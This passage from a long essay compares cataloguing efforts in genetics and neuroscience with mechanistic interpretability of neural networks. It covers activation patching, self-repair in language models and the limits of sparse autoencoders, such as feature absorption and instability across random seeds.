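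The difficulty arises partly because people inherit DNA in long blocks. A harmful variant is inherited along with nearby variants that have no effect, so all of them turn up more often in patients. The worst example was the strongest signal for schizophrenia, on chromosome 6, which covered hundreds of genes and didn't match the pattern around any known variant.

In *Schizophrenia risk from complex variation of complement component 4*, Sekar, Bialas and colleagues (2016) traced a substantial part of that signal to one gene, *C4*, whose protein helps the immune system recognise and clear away microbes and debris. They suspected *C4* because the signal peaked nearby in several groups of patients and an earlier scan had picked out a gene that regulates it. *C4* is awkward to study because people differ in how many copies they have, whether each copy is type A or type B, and whether it is long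 or short. A scan of single-letter variants doesn't measure these differences directly.

So they worked out the forms of *C4* on 222 chromosomes and measured the gene's activity in brain tissue from 245 donors. More copies of type A meant more *C4A* activity. They then used existing scan data from 28,799 patients and 35,986 controls to infer each person's form of *C4* from the surrounding single-letter variants. The four common forms carried relative risks from 1.00 to 1.27, and the risk was higher for forms that produced more *C4A* activity. A given form also carried a similar risk whatever DNA surrounded it, which is hard to explain if a neighbouring variant causes the risk.

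As the hypothesis predicted, *C4A* was 1.4 times as active in brain tissue from 35 patients as in tissue from 70 other people. Sekar and colleagues then used mice to study what the gene does in the brain. Young brains make too many synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and later prune some. Mice without *C4* pruned less. People with very active *C4A* may therefore prune too many synapses in adolescence, around when schizophrenia tends to appear.

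Ten years later, that last step is in doubt. In *Schizophrenia-associated complement C4 impairs synaptic connectivity and decreases microglia-synapse interactions*, Gockel, Nieves-Rivera and colleagues (2026) increased *C4* expression in the frontal cortex of mice. Synapse density fell, as the theory predicts, but microglia, the immune cells that are supposed to do the pruning, moved less and touched synapses less often. In *Divergence of C4A and C4B in first-episode psychosis*, Arjmand, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) still describe the separate roles of C4A and C4B in the human brain as poorly understood. The link between the gene and schizophrenia has held up much better than the explanation of how the gene leads to the disease.

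### Wiring maps

A *connectome* is a map of which neurons connect to which. White, Southgate and colleagues published the first nearly complete one in 1986, in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*. They cut a millimetre-long worm into very thin slices, photographed them under an electron microscope and traced each fibre from one picture to the next. They listed 302 neurons in 118 classes, with about 5,000 chemical synapses.

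Biologists have used the map constantly to work out which cells might carry a particular reflex, but after forty years, nobody can derive the worm's behaviour from it. The map doesn't give the strength of most connections, or in many cases whether one cell excites or inhibits the next. For *Neural Signal Propagation Atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues activated neurons one at a time and measured how signals spread through the head, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results differed from what models based on anatomy predicted, partly because neurons also release molecules that act on cells they have no synapse with.

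Cataloguing has worked better in the fruit fly. *Neuronal Wiring Diagram of an Adult Brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) mapped 139,255 neurons and some 50 million synapses. *A Drosophila Computational Brain Model Reveals Sensorimotor Processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) turned that map into a simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple rule, adding up its inputs, gradually leaking charge and firing at a threshold. When the researchers switched on the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted many of the cells that respond to sugar in real flies and that flies need to start feeding.

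In *Connectome-Constrained Networks Predict Neural Activity Across the Fly Visual System*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network of 64 types of visual neuron, wired according to earlier, partial maps of the fly's visual system. Some quantities, such as the strength of each type of connection, were unknown, so the researchers set them by training the network to detect motion in videos. They used no recordings from flies in the training, yet the activity of the network's neurons agreed with measurements from 26 published studies. The wiring had narrowed down the possible networks enough that a good guess about the system's function determined much of what the wiring left open.

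Some brain mappers now collect data on neurons' activity as well as their wiring from the start. The MICrONS Consortium (2025), in *Functional Connectomics Spanning Multiple Areas of Mouse Visual Cortex*, recorded about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, then sliced up the same cubic millimetre of brain to map its half a billion synapses. Researchers needed both kinds of data to show that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other.

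### How much of the genome does something?

Protein-coding genes take up 1% to 2% of human DNA. The ENCODE project set out to list the functional elements across the whole genome. *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (2012) combined 1,640 datasets from 147 cell types and assigned "biochemical functions" to 80% of the genome. Newspapers announced the end of "junk DNA".

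The figure depends on the definition of "function". ENCODE counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it encoded a product or showed a reproducible biochemical signature, such as protein binding, in at least one type of cell. Being copied into RNA was enough to qualify, and cells copy most of their DNA into RNA at some point.

Graur, Zheng and colleagues (2013) replied sharply in *On the Immortality of Television Sets*. A heart pumps blood, makes a thumping noise and adds about 300 grams to a person's weight, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. By the same reasoning, they argued, DNA has a function if natural selection maintains it, so that damage to it tends to do harm. Comparisons between species suggested that selection preserves less than 10% of the genome. If 80% were functional, at least 70% of the genome would have a function that no mutation could ever spoil, like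 a television set that lasts forever without maintenance.

ENCODE's defenders have a fair answer to part of this criticism. Selection is hard to detect in DNA that evolved recently, and a biochemical signature is a good clue to where a disease variant might act. Several of the consortium's leaders later wrote, in *Defining Functional DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (2014), that biochemical, evolutionary and genetic evidence each provide different information and that none is sufficient alone. That position is sensible, but it abandons ENCODE's headline claim that biochemical activity was enough to call most of the genome functional.

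In *The ENCODE Project: Missteps Overshadowing a Success* (2013), Sean Eddy proposed putting a million letters of random DNA into a human cell and running ENCODE's measurements on it to see how much looked functional. He expected that a good deal of it would, because proteins bind to short sequences that often occur by chance. Without that baseline, readers can't tell how much of the 80% figure reflects the genome's organisation and how much would also appear in random DNA.

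The data themselves have been very useful, and geneticists routinely consult them when a scan points to DNA outside any gene. Graur objected to the way the data were summarized. A figure like "34 million features" can easily cause the same confusion.

### From face cells to populations

For much of the twentieth century, physiologists studied the brain by lowering an electrode beside a single neuron and finding out what made it fire. They found cells that responded to edges at particular angles and, in monkeys, cells that responded to faces. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* how such cells were first taken to explain how a brain represents objects. On that view, a brain recognises a face because its face cells fire.

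One problem was that most cells aren't so particular. In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded neurons in monkeys that were reaching for targets, and found that each cell fired most for one direction but also fired, less strongly, for many others. A simplified cell of this kind follows the rule

$$\text{rate} = 10 + 10\cos(\theta - \theta_{\text{pref}})$$

where θ is the direction of the reach and θ_pref is the direction the cell prefers. Suppose a cell that prefers 0° fires 15 times a second. The cosine must be 0.5, so the monkey is reaching either 60° to one side or 60° to the other, and nothing about this cell can settle which. A second cell that prefers 90° fires about 19 times a second in the first case and about once in the second. The pair of cells specifies the direction, though neither does so alone. Real neurons are noisy, so it takes many of them.

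Hu and colleagues cite later recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers discarded the neurons that were individually selective for some aspect of a task and could still read that aspect from the remaining ones. A catalogue of selective cells would have left out those remaining neurons, even though they carried the information. Researchers who study dynamics then also asked how a population's activity changes over time so that other parts of the brain can use it.

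The discovery of face cells held up, but the description of what they do changed. Experiments with lesions and electrical stimulation confirmed that the cells matter for seeing faces, but did not show what they compute. Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, described faces by 50 numbers for shape and appearance and recorded 205 face cells in monkeys. Each cell's firing rate tracked roughly one weighted combination of the 50 numbers. To check this, they made faces that looked quite different but had the same value for a cell's combination, and the cell responded to them almost identically. The label "face cell" alone would not have led anyone to make those faces. Using the activity of all 205 cells, Chang and Tsao could also reconstruct the face that a monkey was looking at.

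Hu and colleagues argue that interpretability has followed much the same path, with researchers first finding single units that respond to recognisable objects and later doubting whether those units matter most. They don't rule out studying single neurons, because researchers have found units in vision networks that affect the output as their labels suggest. They advise treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and testing it.

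### What the catalogues left out

In all four cases, the cataloguers recorded one kind of fact, but the explanation also needed another. Genome scans recorded single letters of DNA, but people differ in how many copies of *C4* they carry. The worm's map showed which neurons connect but not how strongly. ENCODE recorded biochemical activity without establishing whether losing it would matter, and lists of selective cells described neurons one at a time. More entries of the same kind would not have supplied what was missing. Genetics is a partial exception, because larger samples did improve prediction. The depression score explained 3.2% of the variation in liability in the consortium's earlier analyses and 5.8% in 2025.

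The researchers who filled these gaps had a specific hypothesis by then, and usually an existing catalogue that made it easier to test. Sekar and colleagues used data from 28,799 patients who had already been recruited, and Lappalainen and colleagues used existing tracings of the fly's neurons.

People who train sparse autoencoders have already applied the neuroscientists' lesson by cataloguing directions instead of single neurons. Their catalogues record activity but not wiring, which is the reverse of the worm's map.

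## How does probing a model differ from observing nature?

The wiring map of the worm C. elegans came thirty-seven years before the atlas of its signals. Anyone who downloads a neural network gets the equivalent of both at once. The weights are in a file, and the computer has to calculate every activation to produce the output, so recording the activations takes only a few lines of code. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, notes that biologists have nothing like this access even to the simplest animals. Because every part of a network can be recorded, researchers who can't explain their recordings can't blame an unrecorded region, as they could with a brain.

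Experiments on networks are also easy to repeat. Semmelweis had to compare the mothers of 1848 with different women from earlier years. A researcher studying InceptionV1's wheel neuron can run the same photograph through the network twice, setting the neuron to 0 the second time, and any difference in the output comes from that change. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe such experiments as perfectly reproducible. In practice, computer chips sometimes round sums differently between runs, but the differences are usually tiny.

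Researchers can change any part of a neural network, and do so on a scale that no animal experiment allows. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced the output of each attention head in the language model Pythia-1B in turn and measured the effect over a million tokens. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Experiments on networks have already corrected one assumption in neuroscience. Lindsay cites several studies which found that sharply selective neurons matter much less to a network's performance than neuroscientists' interest in them would suggest.

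Nobody can rerun evolution, but researchers can retrain InceptionV1 from different random starting weights and see whether a car neuron appears again. They can also remove every photograph of a car from the training data and see what happens to the wheel detector. This works well for small networks, but most researchers can't afford to retrain a large commercial model.

Researchers can also build a network whose mechanism they already know. For example, they could set up the two-neuron layer from the first section, with its three overlapping features, train a sparse autoencoder on it and check whether the autoencoder finds all three. Lindsay is wary of relying on such tests, because people who know the answer may steer towards it without noticing, and tidy examples favour tools that find tidy mechanisms. She would rather apply a tool to an ordinary trained network and test the resulting hypothesis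 with a new experiment. The two checks catch different mistakes, so it makes sense to use both.

### Nothing happens without an input

A trained network has no activations until someone gives it an input, so nobody can observe one passively. Birdwatchers choose where to stand, but a heron fishes whether or not anyone is watching.

Every number in a feature catalogue depends on the data someone chose, and sometimes the labels do too. For example, how often Neuronpedia's "dashboard" latent is active depends on the sample of text as much as on the network. It would probably be active more often in a collection of car manuals.

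The text a model trained on is the closest equivalent to a natural habitat, and Rushing and Nanda used it for Pythia. But it is an imperfect choice for a commercial model, which is deployed to answer users' requests.

### Interventions that create unnatural states

Suppose the two-neuron layer belongs to a network that only receives photographs of a single dog, so the layer's activations are (1, 0) for a dog facing left or (0, 1) for one facing right. Using a common technique called *activation patching*, a researcher copies the first neuron's activation from a run on a left-facing dog into a run on a right-facing one. The layer now holds (1, 1), which no photograph of a single dog produces. If a later neuron adds the two activations and subtracts 1, it switches on for the first time. The patch really does have that effect, but the effect plays no part in the network's normal behaviour.

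*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves a more general result. Suppose that all the normal activations for one class of inputs lie within a distance $r$ of a central point. Take the first coordinate from one activation, $u$, and the second from another, $v$. The patched point lies outside the normal region whenever

$$u_1^2 + v_2^2 > r^2$$

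With $r = 1$, the points (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are both inside the normal region, about 0.91 from the centre. Patching gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside it, 1.27 from the centre. In this setting, patching enough pairs will eventually produce a point outside the normal region. The paper also found such shifts in practice, under several common kinds of intervention. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), these include replacing a layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, a common way to test a dictionary.

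Many of these shifts are harmless, and researchers are still working out how to recognise the others. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a toolkit for studying reward models, networks that score other models' answers. The toolkit records each component's normal activations and flags any patched activation that lies far from them. It classes a flagged patch as harmless if it changes the result by less than a tenth of the original difference in scores, and as possibly spurious otherwise. The warning is useful, but an unusual activation can also have a large effect for ordinary reasons.

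*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* recounts a dispute over how often patches mislead. Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can produce the expected output through a normally dormant pathway, while Wu and colleagues questioned how common this is. To help settle such disputes, the paper provides cases where the misleading interventions are already known.

Intervening on a model can produce activations that never occur in normal use, just as an electrode can drive a neuron in a way that never happens naturally. But interpretability researchers can at least measure how far an intervention moves activations from normal, because they can collect as many normal activations as they want for comparison.

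### Parts that compensate for each other

An experiment can also fail to show a real effect. In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the last step turns that total into a score for every possible next token. Researchers can measure how much a layer matters by calculating how much its output directly adds to the chosen token's score, or by removing that output and seeing how far the score falls. Removal should lower the score by at least as much as the output directly added, because later layers also lose anything they would have used from it.

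*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared the two measures in a model with 7 billion parameters, using prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. The measures agreed poorly in most layers, and for most prompts and layers, removal caused the smaller drop. In one example, when the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on other prompts, layer 20 contributed more than before. Some late layers that normally lower the leading token's score also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, so this compensation did not come from dropout.

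Rushing and Nanda measured how much the rest of a network compensates when a single attention head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. On ordinary text, they found that this compensation was common in later layers but varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

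Perhaps 30% of the compensation comes from a step that most researchers had treated as a technicality. Before calculating the scores, the network divides the running total by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it makes the divisor about 2% smaller:

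$$\text{change in score} = (1.02 - 1) \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = 0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$$

More than half the loss has disappeared, although no later component did anything differently.

The result also depends on how a component is removed. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in a smaller Pythia model, on the tokens where it contributed most. The divisor shrank on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from unrelated text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros.

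People sometimes recover from brain damage because other regions learn to take over. In these experiments the weights never changed, so the network could already compensate before anyone removed a component. A small drop after removal is therefore weak evidence that a component does little. However, McGrath and colleagues could identify the compensating layer only because they could read every layer's contribution before and after the removal.

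### Neuroscience on a games chip

Complete access to a system doesn't guarantee understanding. Jonas and Kording (2017) showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* with a much simpler machine, the MOS 6502, a chip used in nearly identical form in Atari's games console. Another team had photographed the chip and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which was enough to simulate it exactly. Jonas and Kording treated the simulation as an animal with three behaviours, the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They ran each game for ten simulated seconds, with nobody playing, and applied the standard analyses of neuroscience.

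Unlike with a brain, the researchers knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on the parts needed to carry it out. One instruction might add the contents of two registers, the chip's small internal stores. The adding circuit consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Many electrical engineering students learn this.

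They began with the equivalent of brain lesions on the chip, forcing each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checking whether the chip still drew the first frame of each of three games. Doing this to any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games, and 186 stopped one. The remaining 45% or so stopped none.

No transistor on the chip is specialised for *Donkey Kong*, although the usual logic of lesion studies would label some of those 186 as *Donkey Kong* transistors. The transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that any program might need, so the results would probably not carry over to other games. The lesions correctly identified the transistors each game needs to start, but they didn't show what any of those transistors compute.

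The other analyses had similar problems:

| Analysis | What it found | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several "types", some with recognisable roles | The chip has one physical type of transistor |
| Relating activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with strong preferences | The five examples shown have no direct connection with brightness |
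| Correlating pairs of transistors | Very weak correlations, as if they were independent | Assuming independence gave badly wrong predictions for 64 transistors together |
| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing which regions' activity predicts that of others | Some real influences, such as registers on the accumulator | It missed others, such as the accumulator's effect on the registers in *Pitfall* |
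| Reducing all activity to six components | Matches with the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

The brightness result is the most worrying one for feature catalogues. Five transistors had activity strongly tied to certain brightness levels but turned out to be doing something else. A cataloguer who labels a latent from the passages that activate it most relies on the same kind of evidence.

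Jonas and Kording thought the lesions would have meant much more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one sum. Better theories would have helped too, since anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas said the results should caution people against collecting big datasets without theories to guide the experiments. He added that the datasets aren't useless, and his own simulation depended on a complete wiring map.

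### Objections to the comparison

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT, some of the audience loved it and others told him he was attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" in the same Science News article. He said that brains vary in their responses and have spare circuits that can take over when others fail. They don't separate software from hardware, he added, because they store what they learn in their connections. They also evolved to be highly specialised, whereas a small team designed the chip.

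Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* objects to the lesion experiment in particular. The chip's design doesn't reserve any transistors for particular programs, so it would be odd to conclude that a transistor served only *Donkey Kong*. The article contrasts this with an experiment on zebrafish larvae, in which researchers moved stripes beneath each fish to make it feel as if it were drifting, and recorded thousands of its neurons as it swam to hold its place. This is close to what Jonas and Kording recommended, since the task isolates one behaviour.

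A trained neural network is as easy to read as the chip, but like the brain it learnt its connections, stores its knowledge in them and can compensate for missing parts. Sejnowski's point about spare circuits doesn't help much here, because lesions are harder to interpret in a system that compensates for them. His point about specialisation is more helpful, because training on photographs of cars can produce a neuron specialised for cars, while nothing in the chip's history could have produced a transistor specialised for *Donkey Kong*. Labels for the parts of a network can therefore be correct, but a neuron's strong response to cars isn't enough to show that its label is.

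Lindsay agrees that neuroscientists should test their tools on artificial systems, but thinks neural networks are a better choice than a microprocessor because their units, like real neurons, add up weighted inputs from many others. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) responds to the chip study by defining success as producing a summary of the computation that is both faithful and concise.

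### Is there a short description to find?

Kording had already considered that no such summary might exist. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they understood how the trained network distinguished cats from dogs, even though every weight was available.

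They explained the difficulty with two games. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. For Go they estimated about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games, and despite centuries of instructional books, nobody has found a short set of rules for playing it superbly. A test that rules out half of those games still leaves about 10¹⁵⁹⁹·⁷, so they considered that kind of hypothesis testing essentially useless. That conclusion seems hasty, because good hypotheses rule out far more than half the possibilities, as the three rules for noughts and crosses certainly do.

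Their main argument is that a capable network has to contain a great deal of information about the world, much of it arbitrary. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. No general principle implies these facts, so a network has to store them somehow. Engineers had compressed networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but could not easily get them below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand even the compressed networks.

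People who expect a simple theory of networks or brains often compare them with a gas, whose behavior can largely be predicted from temperature and pressure without listing the state of every atom. Lillicrap and Kording replied that this works for a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past. Each cell in a brain may be unique, and its state may depend on events as far back as the animal's birth.

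They proposed studying learning instead. A network's architecture, learning rule and training objective fit into a few equations, and engineers who understand them can build new networks for other tasks. They suggested that neuroscientists could likewise focus more on how the brain learns to work and less on how the adult brain works. They acknowledged that somebody might one day find a compact description of a trained network.

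Their argument is convincing for whole networks but weaker for parts of them. For example, the phrase about matching small curves in InceptionV1 was much shorter than the weights it replaced. Lindsay thinks it is reasonable to expect some description shorter than a list of all the weights, and says neuroscientists should want to know if simple explanations turn out to be largely out of reach. The training recipe also helps someone build the next network but doesn't explain why this one gave a particular wrong answer.

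Cataloguers could accept much of what Lillicrap and Kording say. If most of a network's knowledge consists of arbitrary facts about things like balloons, a long list is a sensible way to describe it. The list would still leave out how the network retrieves the right fact and uses it.

### A natural science of mathematical objects

Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask whether interpretability is a natural or a formal science. In a formal science such as algebra, people prove results from axioms, while in a natural science they observe and experiment on physical things. A neural network is a mathematical function made by people, but researchers study it mostly by running experiments. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore call interpretability "The Strange Science", a natural science of objects that are both artificial and formal.

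Most claims about how a language model treats even ten-word prompts have to rest on a sample, as a claim about finches does, because there are too many possible prompts to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷. In the toy car circuit, by contrast, anyone can check all four combinations of wheel and window and prove when the car neuron switches on.

Features have been compared to subatomic particles, which physicists proposed to explain what they could see. Researchers can observe a network's activations and weights directly, but they have to infer that it uses a particular direction to represent cars. A catalogue of features can therefore be speculative even if its record of activations is exact.

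It is also unclear whether people can understand those features at all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that they can, and call this the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. In the strong version, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a network that generalises (performs well on inputs it has never seen), given enough time and good explanations. In the weak version, they can understand most of it. The alternative is that networks rely heavily on "alien concepts", which no explanation could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak version is true, but they don't argue that it is, and they leave a precise statement of the principle to later work.

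Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account of generalisation offers some support. A network can memorise random labels, but to do well on new inputs it must have picked up regularities in its training data, and anything regular has a shorter description. A shorter description isn't always easier to understand, though. They make this point with zip files, and the compressed ImageNet networks are another example.

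The history of science gives mild reason to hope that people can learn alien concepts. Nobody had the concept of entropy in 1800, and now undergraduates learn it. But this evidence is biased, because people can only cite concepts that somebody managed to grasp. In a feature catalogue, an alien concept would probably appear as a latent that reliably affects the output but that nobody can label. A latent that mixes several ordinary features because the researcher chose too small a dictionary would probably look the same.

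## What do the cataloguing tools assume in advance?

Choosing the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary before training amounts to guessing how many features the network has. The autoencoder's design includes several similar guesses, which are easiest to find in the equations.

### Three equations and four guesses

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the standard design as follows, where $x$ is the vector of a layer's activations:

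$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first equation, the encoder, calculates how active each latent is, and the function σ sets negative values to zero. Each latent has one fixed direction. The second equation, the decoder, multiplies each direction by its latent's activation and adds up the results. The sum, $\hat{x}$, approximates the original activations. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to minimize the loss, which is the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty $S$ on active latents. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much the penalty counts.

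Giving each latent a fixed direction assumes that features are directions. Adding the directions assumes that features combine by addition, so that "blue" contributes the same vector to a blue square as to a blue circle. The penalty assumes that only a few features are active at once. Fixing the size of $f$ before training assumes that the network has roughly that many features.

All four guesses are reasonable. Most sentences have nothing to do with dashboards, for instance, so a "dashboard" feature should usually be off. But an autoencoder produces a list of directions whatever the network is like, because its decoder has no other form of output, so a large dictionary of them is poor evidence that features are directions.

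### A third entry for "both"

The most common penalty, called L1, is the sum of the latents' activations, and it can favour adding dictionary entries that aren't needed for reconstruction. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and that three inputs produce the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A dictionary with one entry of length 1 along each axis reconstructs all three inputs, but its activations for (1, 1) add up to 2. If the dictionary also has an entry of length 1 along the diagonal, that entry can produce (1, 1) alone with an activation of √2, or about 1.41.

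| Activations | Penalty with two entries | Penalty with three entries |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Total | 4 | 3.41 |

The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so the larger dictionary has the lower loss and training favours it.

Whether the third entry is a mistake depends on the network. In the two-neuron layer from the first section, the axes stood for dogs facing left and right and (1, 1) stood for a car, so a good catalogue needs all three entries. Leask and colleagues consider a network that represents colours and shapes. If the axes stand for "blue" and "square", then (1, 1) is a blue square, and the third entry is redundant. The activations are identical in the two networks, so no autoencoder trained on them could distinguish the two cases. A researcher would have to check what later layers do with (1, 1).

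Many recent dictionaries replace the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the *k* most active latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. If *k* is 1, the two-entry dictionary can't reconstruct (1, 1), so training again favours adding the diagonal as a third entry. If *k* is 2, the third entry brings no benefit. The researcher's choice of *k* therefore helps determine whether "blue square" gets an entry.

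### Splitting and absorption

The same pressure acts on real dictionaries. As researchers make a dictionary larger, several narrower latents often replace a broad one, a change they call *feature splitting*. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, that split into separate latents for letters, digits and a particular kind of encoded text.

Splitting does little harm if a reader can find all the pieces. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a worse variant. Suppose the first neuron in the two-neuron layer now means "starts with S" and the second means "the word *short*". The layer produces (1, 1) for "short" and (1, 0) for other S-words, but never (0, 1), because "short" starts with S. With entries along the two axes, the sparsity penalty for these two activations would be 1 + 2 = 3. Keeping the first entry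 and moving the second to the diagonal reduces the penalty to 1 + 1.41 = 2.41, and the reconstruction is still perfect.

In this sparser dictionary, the "starts with S" entry is active on every S-word except "short", because the entry for "short" has absorbed it. The diagonal entry would only cause trouble on (0, 1), which it can't help to reconstruct without a negative activation. Since (0, 1) never occurs, nothing prevents the absorption.

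Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption on purpose. They trained an autoencoder with four latents on activations built from four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, broader feature, the broader feature's latent stopped activating wherever the narrower feature's latent was active.

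Chanin and colleagues then found a real case in Gemma Scope, in a dictionary for an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, but it isn't active on "short". Latent 1085, which is specific to that word, is active instead. Its direction overlaps only slightly with a probe's direction for "starts with S", but it makes up the difference by activating about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually would. Setting latent 1085 to zero greatly reduced the model's tendency to give S as the first letter of "short". It no longer had much effect after they removed the latent's overlap with the probe's direction.

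"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones. Someone who reads the examples that activate latent 6510 most strongly would label it "starts with S" and have no reason to suspect an exception. Such exceptions matter more if the label is "deception" and the reader wants to use the latent to detect it.

### Larger dictionaries, different entries

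If dictionaries converge on a network's real features, a larger one should mostly add entries that a smaller one had no room for. Leask and colleagues tested this with eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries. They added entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. A fall in error meant that the entry added information the smaller dictionary lacked, while a rise meant that it duplicated information already there.

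Trying every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. For GPT-2, they treated a latent as new if its similarity to every entry in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were new. One was for the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smallest dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3.

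Small dictionaries leave features out, and larger ones also contain combinations of simpler features. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 latents, to see whether each was a sum of simpler ones. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that they summarised as science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The second autoencoder's dictionary was much smaller than the first, and its entries closely resembled those in ordinary dictionaries of similar size. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

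This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries are combinations like "blue square", but weaker evidence that their parts are the real features, since the second autoencoder has its own sparsity rule. The second autoencoder also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions it was splitting, and the remainder may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is correct and advise researchers to try several for their task.

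### The same data and a different seed

Training a cataloguing tool starts from random weights, which a computer generates from a number called a *seed*. The seed is unrelated to the network under study, so a catalogue of the network's features shouldn't depend on it.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds. They matched each latent in one dictionary with a unique latent in the other, and counted the two as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7. They found that 42% of latents were shared for Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where each autoencoder had about 131,000 latents. Even with nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each dictionary appeared in none of the others.

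Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automated test. Its similarity to the latent assigned to it in the other dictionary was 0.10. A single published dictionary therefore probably leaves out interpretable latents that another seed would have produced.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, training 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. They counted how many of the other runs contained a match for each latent. About half the latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. The average latent reappeared in roughly 75%. This is much more overlap than Paulo and Belrose found, perhaps because the dictionaries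 were smaller and a match required only similar decoder directions.

The stable latents, those that reappeared, also contributed more to reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents at random from each group and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents are active less often, but removing the stable ones still made reconstruction far worse. The labels also differed, with the word "substring" appearing in 39% of those for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones.

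Gerasimov and colleagues suspected that latents can be unstable when several features lie close to a shared plane, or a similar space with more dimensions. Different runs might then describe the same space using different directions, just as two people can describe positions on a tabletop using axes at different angles. To test this, they built artificial activations from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to one plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the dictionaries did recover the plane.

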